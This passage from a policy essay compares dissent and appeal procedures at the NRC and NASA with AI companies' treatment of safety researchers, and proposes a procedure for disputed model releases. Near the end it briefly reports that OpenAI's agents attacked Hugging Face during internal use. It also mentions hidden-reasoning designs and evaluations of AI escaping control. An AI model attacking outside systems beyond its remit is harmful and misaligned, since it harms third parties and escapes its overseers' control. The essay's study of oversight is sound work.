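An employee who disagrees with the decision has 15 business days to appeal. Most appeals go to the executive director for operations, who oversees most of the agency's staff. The commissioners decide appeals from offices that report directly to them. The agency's 2023 goal was to complete an appeal within 77 business days. An appeal does not require a second panel, its result is final, and contractors cannot appeal. Still, NRC employees get both a panel and an appeal, and OpenAI offers neither on its track for safety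 concerns.

### When the file becomes public

While a case is open, the filer may discuss it at meetings of the NRC's advisory committees, including public ones, if she coordinates with her managers. Once the case closes, the file contains at least her opinion, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years.

Someone who files a dissent with the NRC can ask it to publish the file, with or without their name. The official who decided the case makes the final decision on what to release, consulting lawyers where necessary. That official may have an interest in hiding a weak decision, but outsiders can also request the file under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a legal right to many government records.

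Non-concurrence forms can become public in much the same way. The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Record for NCP-2013-010* is one example.

### The Diablo Canyon opinion

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2008 scientists identified the Shoreline fault close to the plant. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, later estimated that this fault and two others nearby could shake the ground with an acceleration of about 0.6 to 0.7 times that of gravity.

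Engineers had assessed the plant against a 0.4 g earthquake and, using less conservative assumptions, against a larger 0.75 g earthquake on the Hosgri fault. The NRC accepted a comparison of the new estimates with the Hosgri earthquake. Peck argued that the plant's licence also required the owner to meet the stricter assumptions of the 0.4 g assessment. He thought the plant should shut down until the owner had shown that its equipment could withstand the shaking in the new estimates.

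Peck first used non-concurrence in 2012, to object to an inspection report. In July 2013 he filed a Differing Professional Opinion under an earlier version of the rules. A panel reviewed it, and in May 2014 the responsible office director rejected it. Peck appealed in June, and the executive director for operations rejected the appeal that September. Neither the panel nor the two officials agreed that the new estimates made the plant unsafe. The NRC then published the case file, a few weeks after the Associated Press reported on Peck's leaked opinion.

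The case took about 14 months, and the NRC let the plant operate throughout. If Peck had been right, the delay could have been dangerous. But the NRC had to answer his argument in writing at two levels, and other engineers could then read both sides. Peck was still working for the NRC, as an instructor, when his opinion became public. That is mildly reassuring, although employers can retaliate against someone without firing them.

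### How often dissent changes a decision

It is hard to measure how often these procedures change a decision, partly because successful objections can leave little public record. If the NRC changes a draft and the employee then agrees to sign it, the official document does not show that she objected, although the NRC keeps her form. If someone withdraws a Differing Professional Opinion after an informal settlement, the file stays internal. The published files may therefore make the procedures look less effective than they are.

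The number of cases may be low partly because staff are afraid to file. In a staff survey that the Union of Concerned Scientists discussed in 2015, 69 percent of NRC staff were willing to use the two procedures. A regulator should worry if nearly a third of its experts might not formally challenge a decision they thought was wrong.

Some reluctance may have come from confusion about the rules. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers define what they expected of the process and explain it to staff. Fear was also a concern. In June 2018 the NRC completed a study of reprisal and chilling effects among staff who raised concerns or differing views, and it revised both directives partly in response. The revisions suggest that the agency took the problem seriously, but they do not show how many people suffered retaliation or whether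 the new rules reduced it.

Under the 2023 directive, managers must ensure that performance appraisals do not penalize employees for using the dissent procedure. An employee who suspects retaliation can go to the NRC's inspector general or the US Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. The inspector general also tries to provide the number of people who allege reprisal and the number of allegations that investigators confirm, so the NRC can check whether the procedure is safe to use.

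The directive also lists a union grievance as an option, but that option may no longer be available, because the NRC (2025) removed references to its union agreement from another directive, citing an executive order on federal labour relations.

### The faster procedure of 2026

In 2024 Congress told the NRC to consider ways to keep any delay caused by a differing opinion in proportion to the opinion's importance for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), based on discussions with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, also favoured scaling the response to the issue's importance for safety.

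The NRC now aims to finish a Differing Professional Opinion in 11 to 21 business days, down from an earlier goal of 135. The target for non-concurrences, which had taken 59 business days, is now 11 to 15. Staff assigned to a case work on it full-time, and the NRC checks whether the same issue has already been dealt with. A new screening tool ranks cases by their importance for safety, and the most important ones receive more resources.

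Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days, which is encouraging, but two cases are too few to show that the procedure can handle a difficult dispute. Neither was a Differing Professional Opinion, for which the old schedule gave a panel 75 business days just to write its report.

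Much of the old delay was probably unnecessary, since reviewers often had to fit cases around their normal work. An answer in three weeks is more useful to an engineer who fears an accident. The screening tool is riskier, because people often disagree about how important a problem is for safety. If the first assessment repeats the mistake the employee is reporting, her case may get too little attention for anyone to discover the error.

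### What went wrong on Columbia

Foam insulation struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch in January 2003. As the shuttle was returning to Earth on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and Columbia broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its report that August, found that engineers had worried about the wing while the shuttle was in orbit and had wanted the US military to photograph it. The board identified three requests for images, but NASA's managers did not pursue them. Managers thought one request was not critical because it had gone through an engineering department instead of the mission's usual chain of command.

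Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it. He told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The board also found that managers expected the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe. The engineers could hardly prove it was unsafe without the photographs.

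NASA already had safety staff, but the board thought they depended too much on the shuttle programme, which paid for much of their work. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and approve any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

### NASA's technical authorities and dissenting opinions

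NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. They work in a separate chain of command from project managers, who do not control their funding. A manager needs the agreement of the relevant technical authority to accept a remaining safety risk. If the risk is to people, such as astronauts, they must also consent.

Anyone on a project team can file a dissenting opinion, which NASA also calls a formal dissent. A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a review at a higher level. If she asks for a review:

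1. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons.
2. They present the dispute to the next level of project management and to the technical authority at that level.
3. If she still disagrees, she can take it higher, and eventually to NASA's administrator, who heads the agency.

A project manager can sometimes go ahead before the dispute is resolved, but must inform the next level of management and the technical authority. This process would have given Rocha a recognised way to take his objection past the managers who had refused the photographs. He would still have had to decide to use it, and to act quickly, because Columbia was in orbit for only 16 days.

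NASA's leaders can still overrule technical objections. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded that the shuttle Discovery was not ready to launch, because foam might break off again. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch anyway. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery's safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, since a flight with an unacceptably high risk will usually succeed. The process ensured that he knew about the objections and took responsibility for overruling them.

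### How these agencies differ from a company

Most permanent staff at the NRC and NASA have civil service protection. The government generally needs a reason related to performance or conduct to dismiss them, and they can appeal. AI researchers employed at will usually have no such protection.

Neither the NRC nor NASA sells a product, whereas an AI company may lose sales to a competitor while it investigates an objection. The NRC charges fees to the companies it regulates, but it makes no profit when it approves a reactor. An organisation can still ignore its engineers without a profit motive, because it may face other pressures. The Columbia board found that pressure to keep to a schedule had influenced NASA's managers.

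Public ownership does not guarantee independence either. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reported that President Trump had fired a Democratic commissioner and replaced the NRC's chair, and that the White House now reviews all of its draft rules. An NRC engineer whose objection could delay a new reactor may therefore face political pressure much like the commercial pressure on an AI researcher whose objection could delay a new model.

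Like AI companies, the NRC has secrets to protect, including classified information and companies' trade secrets. Its staff can include such material in a Differing Professional Opinion if they mark and protect it properly, and the NRC can redact it before publication. But a member of the public who thinks the NRC has withheld too much can sue for the record under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to a private AI company's internal files.

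## What the cases share, and which university rules an AI company could adopt

Most of the people in these disputes had nobody to appeal to. Michael Peck at the NRC is the main exception, and the agency still rejected his objection.

| Case | Dispute | Who decided | Reasons in writing | Appeal | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | Whether a paper could carry Google's name | Two research executives | On the paper, read aloud only; on her job, by email | None known | Paper published within about four months |
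| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Security memo to the board; document sent outside | OpenAI | Not known | None known | He described the memo about two months after his dismissal |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Model designs that hide reasoning; contact with outside researchers | OpenAI, after a security investigation | No, according to the three | None | Concerns public within about a week; OpenAI's evidence still secret |
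| Van Heerden, Louisiana State University, 2005–2009 | Whether levees had broken | The university | Not known | No due process, according to the professors' association; he sued and settled | Army engineers accepted responsibility in 2006 |
| Dong, University of California, 1990–1997 | Results that hurt a sponsor's product | The sponsor, through its contract | Many criticisms, but no specific charge of misconduct | None used | More than six years after the results |
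| Olivieri, Toronto, 1996–1999 | Whether to warn patients about a drug | The sponsor; the hospital on her post | Legal warnings from the sponsor | None; the hospital reversed its decision under pressure | Scientific meeting within a year |
| Peck, NRC, 2013–2014 | Whether a nuclear plant should shut down | Office director, then head of operations | Yes, twice | Yes | About 14 months after he filed |
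| Columbia, NASA, 2003 | Whether to photograph a damaged wing | Shuttle managers | None known | No clear route | About seven months later, in the accident report |

These cases are not a fair sample. A dispute that ends in a quiet compromise rarely becomes a case, and Dong and van Heerden are well known partly because later events supported them, so the table can't show how often employers are wrong. Much depends on luck when there is no procedure. Dong's paper might never have appeared if a newspaper had not taken up the story.

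The drug cases also differ from the AI cases in who employed the researchers. Dong and Olivieri worked for universities that could have defended them against the sponsor, though the universities mostly didn't. In an AI company, the same executives employ the researcher, control the data and sell the product.

### Dismissals over the handling of information

Google said it dismissed Margaret Mitchell for removing confidential files, and OpenAI said it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that Aschenbrenner's teammate Pavel Izmailov reportedly lost his job at the same time over a similar allegation. Including the three researchers of 2026, six people were reportedly dismissed for mishandling information rather than for dissent. Google instead said that Gebru had resigned, and it complained about the tone of an email.

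Employers may be using information rules as a pretext, but the pattern could also appear if every employer were honest. A researcher who wants people outside her team to take a warning seriously has to show them evidence, which is usually confidential. If she expects a dispute, she may also start collecting records. Dissent therefore makes a breach more likely, and an employer who is annoyed with her will probably look harder for one.

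The pattern means that a policy protecting only opinions will fail dissenters when they try to support those opinions, but it is not proof of retaliation. Unclear rules make this worse. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that OpenAI said the three researchers had broken "clear policies", while the researchers wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". Both statements could be true if staff had openly ignored a written rule for months. A company could avoid some of these disputes by giving written permission that names the outside person, the subject and the app.

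### How far the argument for universities applies

The 1915 argument that people must be able to trust that an expert's judgement is her own applies only partly to companies, whose owners can reasonably decide what to research. But when a company publishes a system card to persuade customers and regulators that a model is safe, it asks them to rely on its evaluators' judgement. Readers have good reason to discount a finding that the model is safe if the evaluators could have lost their jobs for finding otherwise.

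This is a reason to protect the conclusions of safety evaluations, and objections to how the company uses them, but not to give every employee the right to study whatever they like.

A company that relies on outside evaluators for credibility still has reason to give its own staff special protection, because the evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. The company also chooses the evaluators, which experts see as a threat to the evaluators' independence, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

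The independence of universities is also open to question. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' involvement in academic research on AI ethics with the tobacco industry's funding of health research, and finds cause for concern about the integrity of the work. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), in a commentary on Gebru's departure, warns that corporate money can skew a field even without explicit censorship. Academic rules protect researchers who have reached an unwelcome conclusion, but they have much less effect on which questions get funded.

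### Written charges

Before dismissing a safety researcher, a company could give her a letter that names the rule she is accused of breaking, the message or document at issue, and the date. She would have five working days to answer, on full pay but without access to company systems.

OpenAI promises in its policy that misconduct investigations will be "fair to complainants and subjects", but it does not promise the accused a written charge. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, with "no details on what I said or did or when". Under the professors' rules, a university could not start a hearing on a charge that vague.

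Employers need to trust people who can see their most valuable secrets. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". The need for trust is a good reason to cut off a suspect's access immediately, but not to withhold the charge. The letter stating the charge could identify a message by its date and recipient without repeating the secret, and the company could secure its records before sending the letter.

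The letter might still help the researcher in court, but a company with good evidence has less to fear from that. The letter would also help the company's directors. OpenAI said in the same statement that it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and directors could check that claim if they had a specific charge and an answer to compare.

### Judgement by peers outside the line of management

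A company could send a disputed safety finding to three researchers who do not report to anyone involved in the decision. As at the NRC, the dissenter would propose one of them. The panel would advise an executive, who would make the decision. OpenAI already has a Safety Advisory Group, but the CEO or the CEO's designate appoints its members.

Peers at an AI company usually own shares in it. Suppose a panel member has $2 million in shares, and a delay would lower their value by 5 percent. Recommending the delay would cost her $100,000. She might still recommend it, but if she recommended release, readers could not be sure that the money hadn't influenced her.

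*Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes removing this conflict. Ryan Greenblatt responded with the strongest objection he knew, which is that evaluators who own shares show they mean it when they make a decision that lowers the company's value, because they lose money too. Colleagues may also be more loyal to evaluators who are ordinary employees than to a separate group that seems to belong to a rival "AI safety" tribe.

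The argument about sacrifice is a reason to trust evaluators when they block a release, but a reason to doubt them when they approve one, because approval protects their own wealth. Outsiders most need to trust the approvals, since those put models into use. Cash pay therefore seems better for permanent evaluators. For an occasional panel, including an outsider would be simpler.

Anthropic has already written suitable conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation's reporting chain, must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family or romantic relationship with anyone who works there. Their organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue, reputation and success. Few qualified people may meet these conditions, because the field is small. Greenblatt, for example,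 helped METR investigate OpenAI and also became a suspect in its leak inquiry.

### Burden of proof on the employer

SB 53's burden of proof requires clear and convincing evidence of a legitimate reason for dismissal. A company could apply the same standard to the dismissal of anyone who had filed a written safety objection in the previous year, even if the law didn't cover the objection. An independent arbitrator could hear the case, as one did for Sang Hea Kil at San José State University.

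Leaks can be very hard to prove, especially if the messages have disappeared. If the burden of proof is high, a company might have to let someone it distrusts keep access to the designs of its next model. It could move her to less sensitive work, but OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes reducing a person's responsibilities to punish her for speaking up.

A better rule would let the company dismiss her on weaker evidence, provided it paid her a year's salary, let her keep the shares she would have earned in that year, and neither accused her of misconduct nor asked her to stay silent. Dismissal on suspicion would then be expensive, and she could go on criticising the company. A rich company could still pay to get rid of its critics, so it should have to report each such payment to the board.

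The burden of proof matters for release decisions too. Columbia's managers expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. An AI company could instead require the people who want to release a model to show that a test was realistic enough to rely on. OpenAI partly does this when it treats a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it cannot rule that out. Nobody can prove that a model is completely safe, so the standard has to be a reasonable case that it is safe, with stronger evidence for worse harms.

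### A right to publish after a fixed delay

A company could let its evaluation team publish the score, the method and any serious dissent 60 days after a release decision. Under this rule, the company could remove specific passages but could not block the report.

METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's safety methods for gpt-oss suggests how a company's publication review might affect an outside evaluator's report. OpenAI's publication review did not change the conclusions, but METR had to remove a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential (METR, 2025). The comparison was part of a discussion of how OpenAI had followed up METR's recommendation to state clear criteria for danger thresholds, so this small edit removed evidence of how the company had responded to criticism.

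A year later Anthropic allowed METR to disagree with it openly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic allowed less of the evidence to be published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

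The most serious difficulty with a right to publish is that, in AI research, the fact that a method works may be both a trade secret and the main evidence of danger. CNA reports that this overlap has led to disputes between companies and evaluators. In the drug cases, by contrast, a sponsor could keep its manufacturing process secret while doctors read the results.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. If evaluators publish only an overall verdict, other scientists have to trust their judgement on questions nobody yet knows how to answer well, and can't tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra accepts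 that trade secrets make complete openness impossible, and METR did not publish the prompts or code it used in the Hugging Face investigation.

Fixed delays could reduce the conflict over trade secrets, which often lose value as competitors catch up. A company could set an expiry date for each trade-secret redaction, say 12 months after publication, and require an executive to justify any extension to the board. Instructions for a weapon would stay secret permanently. Readers would still wait a year for the evidence, and the company may have replaced the model by then, but the evidence could improve the next evaluation.

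### Limits set by competence

An AI company could limit its protection to competent work, as universities do with research. It would protect an objection, even a mistaken one, that identifies the disputed decision, describes the evidence fairly and deals with the obvious counterarguments. This limit would help employers, because a researcher could not turn ordinary criticism of her poor work into a retaliation claim just by calling a test unsafe.

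In its policy, OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was "made with good intent, grounded in sound reasoning, and informed by meaningful debate". That is a sensible test for decision-makers, and a panel could apply much the same one to an employee's objection.

Senior researchers may mistake an unfamiliar argument for an incompetent one. This is more likely in AI safety than in an established science because the methods are so unsettled. The panel should therefore judge how the dissenter reached her conclusion and ignore how many colleagues share it. If her objection is weak, the only consequence should be a short reply explaining what is missing. The company could discipline her for inventing data, but not for reaching a wrong conclusion.

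### Outside censure

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) publicly censures universities that punish dissent or ignore their own procedures. An independent body could do the same for AI companies. The Future of Life Institute already grades AI companies, but mainly from documents and survey answers, whereas the AAUP can send investigators to interview the people involved.

Embedded evaluators could gather that kind of evidence if they could talk to staff in private, as METR proposed in October 2026. But thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four embedded assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic does commission a roughly annual review of whether it followed its main procedures. An embedded evaluator that published a harsh report might lose its access, whereas the AAUP can criticise a university that has refused to cooperate.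 The body that censures companies should therefore be separate from the organisations that work inside them.

Companies might ignore censure, as some universities have for decades. Censure could have more effect in AI, where companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But if the people who care most about safety refuse to work at a censured company, it will have fewer staff willing to object. The AAUP's advice to ask questions rather than boycott seems wise here too.

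### Proposals for independent research

No organisation like the AAUP represents safety researchers across the AI companies. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, another LessWrong post, raises the possibility of a union. One reader objected that suppliers, whether companies or workers, should not collude to fix prices. This objection applies to bargaining over pay, but it has little force against bargaining over how a company handles dismissals. Kil got her job back because her union's contract gave her an arbitrator. A union of safety staff alone might be too small to win such a contract, though, and it would need support from the engineers who build the models.

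METR's October proposal would strengthen outside reviewers through private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks. According to CNA, Anthropic later became more flexible in its negotiations.

*Emerging Technology*, a set of policy proposals from the Federation of American Scientists, calls on Congress to promote independent safety research on released AI systems. One version of this is a safe harbour, which would protect outsiders from legal action when they test a model in good faith. Companies could object that attackers would pose as researchers, so the protection would need conditions, such as reporting flaws to the company before publishing them. A safe harbour would not help an evaluator worried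 about an unreleased model, because it protects outsiders, who have no access to such models.

Researchers also need resources to run their tests. OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20 percent of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had been "struggling for compute", as Transformer reported. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other groups. An AI company could give evaluators a computing budget that product managers cannot cut, and tell the board each quarter how much computing power the evaluators received. NASA protects the funding of its technical authorities in a similar way.

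### A worked procedure for a disputed release

The following hypothetical procedure draws on the cases, and no company is known to use it. In the example, a model has broken into 19 of 40 simulated networks, below the warning level of 25, and the CEO wants to release the model. The head of the evaluation team thinks the simulated networks were much better defended than most real ones. Days are working days, except in the last row.

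| Day | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluation lead | Files two pages stating the disputed decision, her evidence, the likely harm and what result would change her mind |
| 1 | Head of Compliance | Pauses the release, preserves the test records, informs the board's safety committee and gives the lead written permission to share named files with the panel |
| 2 | Head of Compliance | Appoints a researcher from another department as chair, a second from the lead's list and an outside evaluator with no financial interest |
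| 4 | Release manager | Answers in writing and agrees with the lead on a list of undisputed facts |
| 5–9 | Panel | Questions both sides and runs further tests |
| 10 | Panel | Reports on each disputed point, with any minority view |
| 12 | CEO | Decides, and gives written reasons for rejecting any of the panel's advice |
| 14 | Evaluation lead | Accepts the decision or appeals to the board's safety committee |
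| 17 | Board's safety committee | Allows or delays the release, with written reasons |
| 60 calendar days after the final decision | Evaluation team | May publish the score, the dispute and the outcome, without hazardous details or current trade secrets |

The panel and timetable resemble the NRC's, and the list of agreed facts comes from NASA. The 60-day delay comes from research contracts with drug companies. If nobody appeals, the company can release the model on day 14.

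Suppose the panel builds ten networks with ordinary defences, and the model breaks into eight. At that rate it would have broken into 32 of the original 40, well above the warning level. But ten networks are too few for a reliable estimate, because two fewer break-ins would lower it to 24. The panel therefore recommends three more weeks of testing on 40 networks with ordinary defences. If the CEO rejects that advice and the committee agrees, the system card must include the recommendation and the reason for rejecting it.

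A three-member panel that works for five days uses 15 days of researchers' time. If staff used the procedure ten times a year, about the most that NRC staff use theirs, it would take 150 days of researchers' time a year. A large AI company could easily spare that, but it would find a three-week pause harder to accept, particularly if a competitor was about to release a similar model. It might want an exception for urgent releases, such as one that fixes a security flaw. Each exception should require the safety committee's approval, because executives would otherwise soon classify most releases as urgent.

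The procedure would fail if the CEO ignored the pause. A company could make the pause harder to ignore by including the procedure in the safety framework that California law requires it to publish and follow. Otherwise the lead would have to rely on the board.

Some evidence suggests that a board committee can act. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no pushback, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. The group also saw signs that OpenAI's nonprofit was not overseeing the company as independently as it should. If directors routinely accept the CEO's view, an appeal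 will add a three-day delay but rarely change the decision.

A procedure that starts with a release decision would not prevent harm that happens earlier. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them itself. The company could let staff use the procedure before it deploys a model internally, but it makes those decisions more often than release decisions and would face more disputes.

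The evaluation lead could also win the argument about the networks and still lose her job. The permission she received on day 1 covers the files she gives the panel, but not a message she sent to an outside friend a month earlier. If a security team finds that message while the panel is working, the company can dismiss her for it, and the panel will have no say unless the company has also adopted the rules on written charges and the burden of proof.
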